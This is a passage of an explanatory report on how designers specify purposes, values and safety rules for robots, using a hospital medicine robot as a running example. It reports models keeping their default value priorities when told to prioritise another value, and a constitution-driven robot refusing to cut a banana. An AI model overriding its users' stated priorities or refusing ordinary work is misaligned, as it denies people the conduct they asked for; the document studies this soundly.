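Language models wrote the scenes using short profiles drawn from World Values Survey respondents in 64 countries, along with a type of room and a time of day. For each scene, the models wrote up to 17 possible actions, predicted how each person affected would react to each action, and used those reactions to label the action with the value it served. An image generator drew the scene as the robot would see it. Another model discarded unrealistic or incoherent scenes, and one of the researchers spent about 30 hours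 checking the remaining images. Of the 16,000 planned scenes, 54% remained, with nearly seven actions each.

Han and colleagues then tested ten vision-language models used in robotics. They first asked each model to choose the most appropriate action, five times per scene, shuffling the options each time. They compared values using the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each value i a strength p_i such that it beats value j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). Safety and accommodation, which means fitting in with what people are doing, had high strengths across the models. Privacy and the protection of sensitive information had low strengths.

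Many hospitals would also put safety first, so the ranking isn't a mistake in itself. But nobody at the hospital chose it, and it may be hard to change. When researchers told the models to prioritize the value their default choice already served, the models picked a correct action 65–80% of the time. When the requested value conflicted with the default choice, they succeeded only 13–25% of the time.

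Choosing at random would have succeeded about 20% of the time. A model that ignored the instruction and repeated its default would have scored close to zero, so the instruction probably changed some choices, but the models chose the right action no more often than chance. This was only partly because they failed to recognise which action served which value. Even for actions whose value they had correctly identified, they followed the conflicting instruction only 16–29% of the time.

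Training can reduce this failure. Han and colleagues trained one small model on part of the dataset, and its success rate on conflicting instructions in unseen scenes rose from 18% to 78%. However, those scenes came from the same process as the training scenes, and the model improved by less than six percentage points on a separate set of text questions about values.

These results should be applied to real robots with caution. No resident of a real household reacted to any of the actions, so a choice counted as "correct" if it matched the label a language model gave for the value the action serves. The two researchers who audited samples agreed closely with the automatic filters, but they were auditing their own dataset. The scenes may also contain graver threats to safety than to privacy, which would often make choosing safety reasonable whatever one's values. Safety was the main value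 of 27% of the actions, compared with 8% for privacy. The models whose names give their size had only two to eight billion parameters, and larger models may follow such instructions better.

### Written constitutions for robots

Designers can try to leave fewer gaps for a model's defaults to fill by writing a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that goes at the start of the model's prompt, before the user's instruction. OODA Loop reported that Google DeepMind's AutoRT, a system for collecting robot training data, had a constitution inspired by Asimov. People wrote that one by hand, but Sermanet and colleagues later had models generate the rules from examples of things going wrong.

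The process began with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. A vision-language model proposed adding something dangerous, such as a chainsaw on the table or a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then described several situations that the new picture might show, listed good and bad instructions for each, and wrote rules that would exclude the bad ones. The chainsaw picture led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

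This process yields thousands of rules, many of them near-duplicates. A merging program keeps only the rules that the constitution doesn't already cover and that create no ethical conflict. An amending program has a language model describe a case in which following a rule would be wrong, rewrites the rule to handle that case, and repeats. The First Law, for example, could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient, so the program added the idea of minimising harm.

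To test the results, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark from generated pictures, dilemmas and reports of real injuries treated in US hospitals. In one question, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and is about to leave without putting up warning signs. The model labels an instruction as violating the constitution or not, and its score is the share of labels that match human judgements of whether the instruction is undesirable.

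The researchers also ran the test with a reversed prompt, which told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still strictly obeying its constitution. The reversal makes little difference to a rule against leaving a fenced area, because checking that rule takes no moral judgement, whereas the effect of a rule to be good depends entirely on what the model takes "good" to mean. The reversed score is therefore a rough measure of how far a constitution's wording determines the model's answers without relying on its moral judgement. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro throughout.

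| Constitution | Length in characters | Score, normal prompt | Score, reversed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 rules generated from images | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| The same 32 rules, amended ten times | 66,803 | 85.7% | 76.9% |
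| 128 rules generated from science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The last constitution had the highest average of the two scores, 84.3%. Some of its lead may be luck, because it was the best of 339 that the researchers compared. The row without a constitution is not quite comparable with the others, because there the model had to answer a different question, whether the instruction was undesirable.

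Amending improved the generated rules a great deal but made the Three Laws worse. This is possibly because "minimise harm" correctly allows surgery but requires the model to weigh harms, whereas a flat ban on injury leaves it less to decide.

### General principles or specific rules

The argument for general principles is that they cover situations nobody listed, and a hospital corridor produces far too many to list. Specific rules also misfire in cases their writers didn't foresee. In a live demonstration, Sermanet and colleagues' system objected to cutting a banana because a rule in its constitution protected fragile items. The benchmark scores partly support the argument. With the normal prompt, the short "Good Person" constitution scored slightly higher than one more than 300 times as long.

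The reversed prompt weakens the case for general principles by showing how much of their success comes from the model. When the model's sense of good and bad was reversed, "Good Person" lost 27 points, while the longest constitution lost seven. A hospital may well install a robot whose default priorities differ from its own, though nobody expects it to install one with inverted morals. The models in RobotValues had default priorities and often kept to them when told otherwise.

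Two models can also interpret the same principle differently. On the injury questions, adding the Three Laws lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 89.7% to 87.6% and raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. These differences come from only a few questions, so they are weak evidence.

The evidence favours specific rules where the designer has reason to think the model will judge differently from the people it serves. When the model's judgement is sound, the evidence doesn't show whether specific or general rules give better answers. For the medicine robot, privacy is an obvious place for a specific rule. "Never say a patient's name aloud in a corridor" leaves the model little to decide, and a general clause about respecting patients can cover what the hospital failed to list. It is still untested whether such a rule would overcome the defaults in RobotValues, because Han and colleagues asked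 the models to prioritise values and did not give them detailed rules.

A specific rule is still of little use if the robot can't tell when it applies. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* with ASIMOV-2.0, a second version of the benchmark. They gave models a picture and a definite limit, for example that the robot must use two arms for objects between 10 and 20 kilograms and cannot lift anything heavier. The models had to point to the objects that the robot could safely handle. The models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The three leading models of the time recognised the likely injury in written scenes 92.3% of the time on average, so scores on written questions were little help in predicting whether models could apply a rule to what they saw. Training on 200 examples brought one model's violation rate below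 those of all the others.

Even this version of the test scores answers about pictures and videos, not a robot's movements. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, finds that benchmarks of written answers cover little of what happens when a machine carries out its plan. Google DeepMind's newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, is somewhat closer to action. It tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and calls for human help when uncertain, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026).

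The planning model that Google DeepMind released alongside this benchmark can stop a humanoid robot when someone comes near and resume work once the area is clear. But its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, and the first setting it lists is healthcare.

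## From a general purpose to goals in a particular place

The rule "Never say a patient's name aloud in a corridor" applies in every hospital, but to follow it in a particular one, the robot has to work out whether the open waiting area by the lifts counts as a corridor. It also has to work out what the rest of its purpose requires there. The pharmacy manager wants medicines to reach the nurses before each dose is due, on whatever ward the robot serves. A goal is a condition that would fulfil this purpose on a particular ward, and grounding is the process of finding such goals.

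Baldassarre and colleagues divide the route from purpose to goal into steps and give formulas for them. They published their framework in March 2024 and revised it in April 2025 under a new title, *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*. The EU partly funded the work through the PILLAR-Robots project. According to CORDIS, the EU's register of funded research, the project also planned to build demonstration robots that use purposes to direct their learning.

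### Robots that learn before they know their tasks

The framework is for open-ended learning robots, which keep acquiring skills on their own without an assigned task. Researchers have used the term "open-ended learning" loosely. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) reduce it to one property: an open-ended process produces, from time to time and without end, things an observer considers novel. In a robot, these may be goals it sets itself and then learns to reach.

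Such a robot runs on intrinsic motivation, meaning that it earns reward for learning and not for a useful result. It may seek situations unlike those in its memory, or events that it predicted badly, or goals that it is getting better at reaching. People set it tasks only later. Baldassarre's group therefore judges the learning by

θ* = arg max E[R(g)]

where θ stands for the settings of the robot's controller and R(g) is its performance on a goal g. The average, E, runs over all the goals that someone might later set in that place.

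This works in a laboratory with a few objects on a table, where the robot will probably have practised whatever the user asks for. A hospital offers far more to learn, and a medicine robot exploring at night might find that lift buttons light up and practise calling lifts until morning. Baldassarre and colleagues give more harmful examples, in which a robot searches a personal bag, breaks something fragile or enters a forbidden room. They want a purpose to narrow the robot's learning to what people need, without anyone listing the tasks.

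### Purposes, goals and states of the ward

The framework has three levels. The first is people, who have purposes and, in each place, human goals, which are what they would observe there if the purpose were fulfilled. The second is the robot, which has its own version of both. Its purposes (the 2024 text calls them "desires") are either *needs*, which the designer builds in, or *missions*, which the robot learns from its users. Its goals are the sensor readings that it treats as success. The third level is the place itself, with its physical states.

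To write down a purpose, the designer first chooses a purpose space P, whose dimensions are the things the purpose is about. For the medicine robot, these might be the share of the order in a nurse's hands and the minutes left before the dose is due. A utility function f then gives each point p in the space a value. The purpose is the set of points whose value is not zero:

P* = {p ∈ P : f(p) ≠ 0}

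Suppose the manager gives a value of 1 to handing over the whole order in time, 0.5 to handing over at least half of it in time, and 0 to everything else. The purpose is then the set of points with at least half the order handed over and no minutes overdue. Negative values can mark results to avoid, but those results need a separate set. Otherwise the formula puts giving insulin to a visitor in the same set as giving it to a nurse.

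This notation makes the two faults easier to locate. If a purpose is too narrow, the space lacks a needed dimension, so a calm delivery and one that frightened a patient become the same point. If a purpose is too vague, nobody has specified f. "Help the ward run smoothly", for example, specifies neither the dimensions nor the values.

The purpose produces a goal once there is a place to apply it to. Let q be something a person could observe in place d, and let h(q) be the point in the purpose space that it corresponds to. The human goal there is

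Q_d = {q : h(q) ∈ P*}

or every observation that counts as fulfilling the purpose. On Ward 4, it includes the sight of a nurse at the desk holding the insulin with ten minutes to spare. The robot's goal has the same form, with sensor readings in place of human observations and the robot's purpose in place of the human one.

Each goal picks out a set of physical states. Write H_d for the states that people would observe as success in place d, and R_d for the states that the robot's sensors would register as success. The robot's purpose is aligned with the human one if

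H_d = R_d for every place d.

Baldassarre and colleagues call this triangular alignment, because the human's purpose and the robot's both refer to the same states of the world. The nurse and the robot can perceive those states differently. She sees the insulin in her hand, while the robot might register a staff card at the drawer and a drop in the drawer's weight.

If a nurse unlocks the drawer and a visitor takes the medicine, the resulting state belongs to R_d but not to H_d, and a patient could miss a dose. If the nurse takes out a single tablet, too light for the scale to register, the state belongs to H_d but not to R_d, and the robot waits unnecessarily.

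Partial alignment can still be useful, and the framework allows for measures of how much the two sets overlap, perhaps weighted by utility. However, a measure weighted only by the manager's utilities would ignore the worst mismatch, a visitor walking off with the medicine, because that outcome has zero utility in the manager's purpose. The condition also covers every place, but the manager can test only a few.

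Four sub-problems remain: weighing purposes against each other, matching the robot's purposes to the human ones, grounding them, and learning the skill to reach the resulting goals.

### Weighing purposes

A robot with several purposes needs some way to choose between them. The designer can put them in a strict order, so that, for example, safety must be fully satisfied before deliveries count. A less strict method is to multiply the utility of each purpose by its priority and compare the results.

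Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate the choice with a robot that lives near a person and a battery charger. Reaching the charger has an energy utility equal to the missing fraction of the charge, so it is worth 0.7 when the battery is at 30%. The user then gives the robot a mission to visit the person during the day, and each visit is worth 1. The robot also visits at night, when the person is asleep, and loses no utility for doing so because the mission covers only the day.

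In the 2024 version of the story, the user fixes this by adding two purposes. Recharging at night scores up to 1, and visiting at night scores −10. If the robot does both in one night, it scores −10 + 1 = −9. The robot can still recharge by day without penalty, and the paper suggests that the user might later forbid that too. Forbidding daytime recharging would be a bad fix for a hospital robot, which could use up its battery on a busy morning and be stranded in the corridor at noon.

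The 2025 revision multiplies each utility by a priority. If the mission has priority 10 and energy has priority 2, the robot recharges only when its energy utility is more than five times its mission utility. With priorities of 5 and 2, the energy utility must be more than two and a half times the mission utility. Suppose the medicine robot has a delivery waiting, and its energy utility is again the missing share of its charge.

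| Mission utility of the waiting delivery | Priorities 10 and 2: recharges first if the battery is below | Priorities 5 and 2: recharges first if the battery is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.2 | never | 50% |
| 0.3 | never | 25% |
| 0.5 | never | never |

The two settings lead to different choices only when the energy utility is between two and a half and five times the mission utility. If every delivery is worth 1, as every visit is in the 2024 story, the energy utility never gets that high, and the robot runs its battery flat under both settings. So whether the second setting is an improvement depends on the utilities' scales. An engineer who measured energy from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1 would turn priorities of 10 and 2 into the equivalent of 10 and 10. A manager who adjusts the priorities without knowing the scales can't predict what the robot will do.

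The framework also lets the robot choose between purposes at random, using a softmax rule that makes the stronger purpose more likely. The scale of the utilities matters here too. Weighted utilities of 2 and 1 give the stronger purpose a 73% chance, and doubling both raises it to 88%, although their ratio stays the same.

This scenario is imagined, with the robot's movements chosen to show how the scores would change. It illustrates the arithmetic but is not evidence that a robot would learn the intended habits. The revised version is also inconsistent about the mission's priority at night, which is 10 in the text but zero in a figure caption. At zero, any shortage of charge would outweigh the mission, whereas at 10 the mission could still take precedence.

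Romero, Bellas and Duro (2021), in *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design or Purpose*, had already proposed balancing a robot's drives automatically instead of setting the numbers by hand. That removes the guesswork, but somebody still has to decide what a good balance would achieve.

### Matching the robot's purpose to the human one

The designer can hardwire a purpose as a need, such as keeping the battery charged or steering around obstacles. Users then don't have to explain the purpose, and the robot doesn't have to infer it. But the designer has to choose it before seeing the ward, so this method suits purposes that hold in any hospital and is poorly suited to local changes, such as Ward 4 moving its medicine room.

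Users can instead show the robot examples of success, or say "Robot: well done!" when it succeeds, and let it infer the mission. But a set of successes fits many purposes. Suppose the manager shows the robot ten good deliveries. In all ten, a nurse was present, the drawer was open, the robot stood at the desk, it was daytime and the lights were on. The manager might require any combination of these five facts, which leaves 2⁵ = 32 candidate purposes. An eleventh delivery of the same kind would rule out none of them. A failure is more informative, because showing the same scene without a nurse and marking it as wrong rules out the 16 candidates that don't require a nurse.

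Instructing a robot in language is quicker than either, because the human's purpose and the robot's can be the same sentence. Baldassarre and colleagues think this may be the only existing case in which human and robot purposes share one space. They also warn that language is ambiguous and partly subjective, so a person and a robot can ground the same sentence differently.

Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, tested how often this goes wrong. In their system, one language model restates the user's purpose, a second splits it into missions, and a third writes a *drive* for each mission. A drive is a formula that equals zero when the mission is fulfilled and grows as the robot gets further from fulfilling it. For each of three tabletop purposes, the researchers wrote 15 vague instructions, such as "Place the apples where they belong", and compared them with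 full descriptions of what the user wanted, rating their similarity on a scale where 1 means identical meaning.

The vague instructions scored between 0.4 and 0.6. A picture of the intended result helped the first model restate them more accurately, but the restatements were consistently close to the full descriptions only when the model could also question the user. Even then, an expert judged the drives invalid in 6 of 15 cases for the hardest purpose, stacking cylinders by size. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attribute this to remaining ambiguity in the restated purpose. The expert's check is probably better evidence than the similarity scores, since "red on the right, green on the left" and its opposite use the same words and could easily score as similar.

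Repeated runs produced essentially the same drives when the purpose was clear, but often produced different ones when it was ambiguous. A designer can therefore easily test a purpose for vagueness by translating it several times and comparing the results. This won't catch every error, because a model with a strong default may produce the same wrong drives each time.

For the medicine robot, combining the methods seems sensible. The manufacturer can hardwire its general requirements, the manager can describe the deliveries in words, and the nurses can correct the robot's interpretation with examples that include failures.

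### Grounding the purpose on a ward

A robot with the right purpose still has to work out what would fulfil it in its particular surroundings. Baldassarre and colleagues sketch a solution in which the robot identifies the objects in view, checks which of them the mission involves, and imagines an arrangement that would satisfy the mission. If the mission is to sort fruit into different containers, and the robot sees two apples, two pears and two containers, it might imagine the apples in the first container and the pears in the second. The reverse would satisfy the mission equally well, though the owner of the fruit may prefer one arrangement to the other.

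Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues use language models to supply the cultural knowledge that people use to fill such gaps. That knowledge isn't enough for one of their own tasks, sorting cylinders by colour into baskets. In the full description, the red cylinder goes into the green basket and the blue one into the yellow basket, which nobody could work out from general knowledge and the words "sort by colour". Hospitals have many such arrangements. If Ward 4 keeps its insulin fridge in a room marked "Linen", the robot needs to learn this from someone on the ward.

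Grounding can also make an adequate purpose too narrow. Another task was to put a red apple on the right side of the table, and the third model wrote the drive

max(0, 0.5 − x)

where x is the apple's position from left to right and 0.5 is the middle. The drive reaches zero once the apple is at or past the middle. It would also be zero for an apple that had rolled off the right-hand edge, because the formula contains neither the apple's height nor the end of the table. (This is a simplified form of the original code.) The words "of the table" were in the purpose and disappeared in the translation. A drive for the medicine robot that measured only its distance from the nurses' desk would have the same fault if the robot could get equally close on the other side of a locked door.

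### Acquiring the skill

A robot that knows its goal may still be unable to reach it. How much it has to learn depends on what the user will accept. C(o) is the chance that the robot reaches a goal o in one attempt. If any one way of fulfilling the purpose will do, the robot needs a high C(o) for its best goal. If the user will choose among the goals later, it needs a high average C(o) over all of them. A robot that succeeds on 99% of trips to Ward 4 and 40% of trips to each of four other wards scores 0.99 by the first standard but only about 0.52 by the second. The instruction "Learn to deliver medicines" doesn't specify which standard applies, so the manager has to choose one.

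In *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025) tested whether a spoken purpose can help a robot meet the second standard for one class of tasks. They simulated a robot arm on a table with a red, a green and a blue cube and two boxes. The user could say "learn to manipulate blue objects" or the same for green. Software turned the speech into text, a vision program listed the objects on the table, and a language model picked out the relevant ones.

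The system used that choice to start the arm near a relevant object and to add two rewards to the usual reward for novelty. One was for coming within 15 centimetres of the object, and the other was for lifting it at least 5 centimetres. All three rewards had equal weight.

The researchers then set the arm 24 goals, each given as an image. Six were postures, two involved reaching a cube, eight pushing one, and eight placing one in the correct box. The last three kinds were split equally between the green and blue cubes, and the red cube was only a distraction. For comparison, the researchers trained an existing open-ended learner, LEXA, which seeks novelty, and their own reconstruction of another, ALAN, which seeks to change its surroundings and also starts near objects. They trained LEXA nine times and every other version three times.

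The arm with a purpose did significantly better than the other two on goals that involved the relevant cube. It learned to place that cube in a box, which the others never began to learn. Neither pushing nor placing had earned a reward during training. This arm did somewhat worse with the other cube. All the systems did about equally well on postures, with the ALAN reconstruction slightly behind.

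This is fairly good evidence that a purpose can focus a robot's learning, though it comes from one simulated table and few training runs. Much of the benefit may come from the reward for lifting, since a cube has to leave the table before it can go into a box. The experiment did not separate the effect of that reward from the effect of choosing the object. It also did not test the language model much, because "blue objects" is very hard to misread when the right choice is a blue cube. "Support the nurses" would be much easier to misread, and if the model picked the wrong objects, the robot would do all this extra practice with them.

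The loss of skill with the other cube is more worrying for a hospital than it was for the experiment, where the irrelevant object was a distraction. A patient's walking frame is also irrelevant to delivering medicines, and a robot that has spent its practice on drawers and desks will have learned less about how a frame moves when something touches it. A designer who uses a purpose to focus learning should therefore treat any object the robot could damage as relevant.

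Purposes expressed as drives can also direct learning. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues gave a robot the purpose of putting a red cylinder in a box and pressing a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials each, the robot learned to reach the goal consistently in three or four steps, close to the minimum possible. *An LLM-Driven Closed-Loop Autonomous Learning Framework for Robots Facing Uncovered Tasks* (2026) gives the language model a larger role. When the robot meets a task it can't yet do, the language model helps analyse the task, choose what kind of model to train and plan which data to collect.

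### What an end state leaves out

A goal in this framework is a set of end states and does not include how the robot reaches them. The medicine robot's 90-second run past the patient and its 110-second run behind the patient both end with a nurse holding the medicine in time, so they satisfy the goal equally well.

An avoidance purpose can fix part of this. Being within half a metre of a patient is a state, so the designer can give it a negative utility and count it whenever the robot passes through it. That doesn't help when the harm depends on a whole sequence of states. A vaccine that has spent an hour in a warm lift looks the same on delivery as one that stayed cold, and no single minute in the lift would have spoiled it. If the designer anticipated this problem, they could add the minutes spent above a safe temperature to the robot's record of its state, which would make the two deliveries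 different end states.

The order of steps causes a similar difficulty. Given the purpose of arranging two apples, the system built by Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues produced four missions, including "red apple in hand" and "green apple in hand". One gripper can't hold both apples in different places, so no end state fulfils all four. The system encodes the order by giving later missions higher weights, from 0.2 for picking up the red apple to 0.8 for putting down the green one. The weights therefore have to represent both how much each step matters and when it should happen. Baldassarre and colleagues point out that utility functions usually assign value to a single state, whereas reward functions can assign value to the changes between states and the actions that cause them.

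## Writing the purpose as rewards, constraints and measurable rules

Designers cannot use an end state to specify the order of two steps or to account for an hour spent in a warm lift, so they also use forms for evaluating the whole trajectory. The choice of form comes up even for ordinary jobs. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, consider an employer who wants to replace a cleaner with a robot. The employer could specify actions (where and how to sweep), objects (which kinds of dirt to remove) or a result (how the floors and shelves should look afterwards). They also ask how the employer would tell the robot about unplugging devices that are in the way, or about the risk of breaking something, which a human cleaner rarely needs to be told.

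### One purpose in four forms

Suppose the pharmacy manager wants the robot to deliver each medicine to a nurse within ten minutes of the order, without crowding anyone on the way. An engineer could write this purpose in at least four forms.

| Form | The medicine robot's purpose |
|---|---|
| End state | A nurse holds the medicine, and at most 600 seconds have passed since the order |
| Reward function | +1,000 for a handover in time, −1 for each second of the trip, −15 for each second within half a metre of a person |
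| Constraint | Never be within half a metre of a person |
| Temporal-logic formula | F[0,600](handover) ∧ G[0,600](moving → distance ≥ 0.5) |

In the formula, F means "at some moment in this interval", G means "at every moment in this interval", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". Times are in seconds and distances in metres.

The reward function lets the robot trade any quantity it scores against any other. Suppose the 90-second run from earlier spends two seconds within half a metre of the patient. It scores 1,000 − 90 − 30 = 880, while the 110-second run behind the patient scores 890, so the robot waits. If waiting added 40 seconds instead of 20, the robot would squeeze past. A reward is therefore a good way to express preferences that people would trade against each other, such as speed and battery use, but a bad way to express anything the robot should not be able to sacrifice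 for a faster delivery.

A robot can't break a constraint in exchange for more reward, but the constraint has to be exactly right. Read literally, the constraint in the table forbids the delivery, because a nurse who takes a medicine out of the drawer has her hand inside the robot. The reward function has the same mistake in a milder form. If she takes twenty seconds to unload the drawer, the robot loses 300 points, which gives it a reason to hurry her. The formula avoids this by applying the half-metre rule only while the robot is moving. People wouldn't notice the problem in the English sentence "keep half a metre away from people", because a human porter would never apply it to handing something over.

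Rewards also have trouble with tasks that depend on the past. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) describes an underwater robot that must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, while avoiding coral. Where it should go next depends on which of the two it has already visited, and this can't be determined from its present position. The usual methods for learning a reward or a policy from demonstrations can't handle such tasks, because they assume that the present state is enough to decide the next step. The rewards and policies they learn are also tied to the surroundings used in training.

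A medicine robot that serves Wards 4 and 6 on one trip has the same problem when it reaches the lift. Watanabe and colleagues represent such a task as a finite automaton, a diagram of stages with rules for moving between them. Here the stages would be "neither ward served", "only Ward 4 served", "only Ward 6 served" and "both served", with the last marking the task as complete. An engineer could add the same memory to the state that a reward function uses, but would first have to notice that the robot needs it.

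Temporal logic was designed for statements about order and time. Its simplest common version, linear temporal logic (LTL), treats a run as a sequence of moments. G(x) means that x always holds, F(x) that it holds at least once, and X(x) that it holds at the next moment. The expression x U y, read "x until y", means that y eventually holds and that x holds until then. Signal temporal logic, used in the table, adds clock times and measured quantities such as distance. In its basic form, this logic treats a formula as either satisfied or not, so a delivery after 601 seconds fails as completely as no delivery. A reward can easily penalize a late delivery less than a missing one.

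### Goals to reach and conditions to keep

F and G correspond to the two kinds of goal that Sifakis distinguishes. A transient goal, such as charging the battery to 80%, needs F, and an invariant goal, such as avoiding collisions, needs G. If an engineer confuses the two and writes F(drawer locked), the robot satisfies the formula by locking the drawer once in the pharmacy, and it can then drive through the hospital with the drawer open.

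Proving a violation also takes different evidence for the two kinds. A single log entry can prove that the robot broke a G rule, but no log can prove that it broke F(handover), however long the nurse has waited, because the robot might still deliver later. Adding a deadline solves this, since F[0,600](handover) is false once ten minutes pass without a handover. A manager who wants to hold a supplier to a goal should therefore give the goal a deadline.

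Much of a robot's work combines both kinds. The hospital wants a delivery for every order, which is

G(order → F[0,600](handover))

or "whenever an order arrives, a handover follows within ten minutes". Without the outer G, the formula would cover only an order that arrives at the very first moment.

### Combining several aims

Most purposes contain more than one aim, and the aims conflict. Suppose the medicine robot can reach Ward 4 by three routes.

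| Route | Minutes | Expected bumps per 100,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 4 | 9 |
| Outpatient corridor | 9 | 5 |
| Service tunnel | 12 | 1 |

A *weighted sum* multiplies each aim by a weight and adds the results. If a bump counts as much as half a minute, the routes cost 8.5, 11.5 and 12.5, and the robot takes the main corridor. If a bump counts as much as two minutes, they cost 22, 19 and 14, and it takes the tunnel. (The trouble with scales that affected the priorities in Baldassarre and colleagues' framework affects every weighted sum.)

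No weight makes the robot choose the outpatient corridor. If a bump is worth w minutes, that route beats the main corridor only when w is above 1.25, and it beats the tunnel only when w is below 0.75. This is because splitting trips evenly between the main corridor and the tunnel would average 8 minutes and 5 bumps, which is better than the outpatient corridor's 9 minutes and 5 bumps. But a nurse who needs one particular medicine within ten minutes depends on a single trip, so she may well prefer the outpatient corridor, which the weighted sum can never select.

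A *strict order* compares routes on the most important aim and uses the next aim only to break ties. If avoiding bumps comes first, the robot takes the tunnel, even if the tunnel takes an hour or saves only a hundredth of a bump. Estimated risks are almost never exactly equal, so the second aim rarely affects the choice.

A *strict order with permitted slack* fixes this by treating routes as good enough on the first aim if they come within a set margin of the best. If the margin is four bumps, the outpatient corridor and the tunnel both qualify, and the robot takes the outpatient corridor because it is faster. So the same table can lead to any of the three routes:

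| Rule | Route chosen |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, one bump worth half a minute | Main corridor |
| Strict order, bumps first | Service tunnel |
| Strict order, bumps first, slack of four | Outpatient corridor |

With slack, the robot will use up the whole margin for a trivial gain, so it would accept four extra bumps to save one second. And because the margin is measured from the available route with the fewest bumps, opening a new route can change the robot's choice even if the robot never uses it. Suppose the hospital opens an hour-long basement path with no bumps. Only routes with at most four bumps now qualify, so the robot switches from the outpatient corridor to the tunnel. A fixed limit of five bumps would avoid this, but the robot would have no permitted way to deliver on a day when every open route exceeded the limit.

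Watanabe and colleagues leave the trade-off to a person. Their program calculates the Pareto front, the set of options where improving any aim would make another worse. All three original routes are on it, so a manager who saw the list could pick the outpatient corridor. The program trades off only the robot's running costs and the user's preferences about how it does the task. Safety is a separate requirement that every option has to meet. That seems the right division for a hospital too, although no route there eliminates the risk of bumps, and someone still has to decide what level of risk counts as safe.

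### Turning "be careful" into a distance

Engineers of self-driving cars have gone furthest in making such a decision explicit. The law in many countries imposes a duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, turned this duty into a set of formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

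RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It doesn't require that the car never be in one, because a car with traffic on every side can't stop the others from hitting it. RSS formalises five common-sense rules, such as not cutting in recklessly and being careful where visibility is poor. The first rule is not to hit someone from behind, which requires keeping a safe distance.

The calculation assumes a reasonable worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes some time to respond, and meanwhile it accelerates. Then it brakes until it stops. The smallest safe distance is

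d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)² ÷ (2b_r) − v_f² ÷ (2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car will brake at a rate of at least b_r, and the front car at a rate of at most b_f.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s², b_r is 4 m/s² and b_f is 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 7.9 metres and accelerates to 16.5 m/s. It then takes another 34.0 metres to stop. The front car stops in 14.1 metres, so the safe distance is 7.9 + 34.0 − 14.1 = 27.8 metres.

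Given these numbers, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following the rule never hits the car in front. While the distance is safe, the cars are not touching. When it becomes unsafe, the rear car must start braking within the response time and continue until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The safe distance is calculated to leave enough room for this, so the cars don't collide, and the argument then repeats from a safe position. The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than assumed and doesn't reverse.

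Choosing the parameters still requires a judgement about what counts as careful. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance falls from 27.8 to 16.5 metres on the same road at the same speeds. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the formal side of the model, describes b_r as the rear car's maximum *comfortable* braking rate and b_f as the front car's maximum emergency rate. Deciding how hard a car can brake before its passengers are uncomfortable is much like deciding how quiet a robot should be at night.

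If the front car might stop instantly, the safe distance in the example becomes 41.9 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that cars keeping such distances would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values used in the calculation, which could differ between robots and human drivers and between dry and icy roads.

A formula can also fail outside the conditions it was derived for. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that a rear car with better brakes than the front car may need a different formula, because the gap can be smallest while both cars are still moving. If b_r is 8 and b_f is 4 in the example, the original formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the rear car needs about 2.4 metres because it is still accelerating when the front car starts to brake.

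The medicine robot could use the same rule when following a walking patient, who can stop almost instantly. Suppose it travels at 1.5 metres per second, responds in 0.2 seconds, accelerates at up to 0.5 m/s² and brakes at 1 m/s² to protect its load. It must follow 1.6 metres behind to avoid touching a patient who stops suddenly, or 2.1 metres behind to stay at least half a metre away. A robot that followed at exactly half a metre would break the half-metre constraint as soon as the patient stopped.

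### The careful and competent driver

Britain defines its safety standard for self-driving vehicles in words. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which these vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, this phrase is already the legal benchmark for judging human driving.

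The government published a draft of the ten principles in its consultation document *Automated vehicles* on 17 June 2026. Vehicles should, for example, behave predictably, respond to hazards proactively, and adapt to the weather so as to "maintain safe margins". The draft doesn't specify how many metres a safe margin is.

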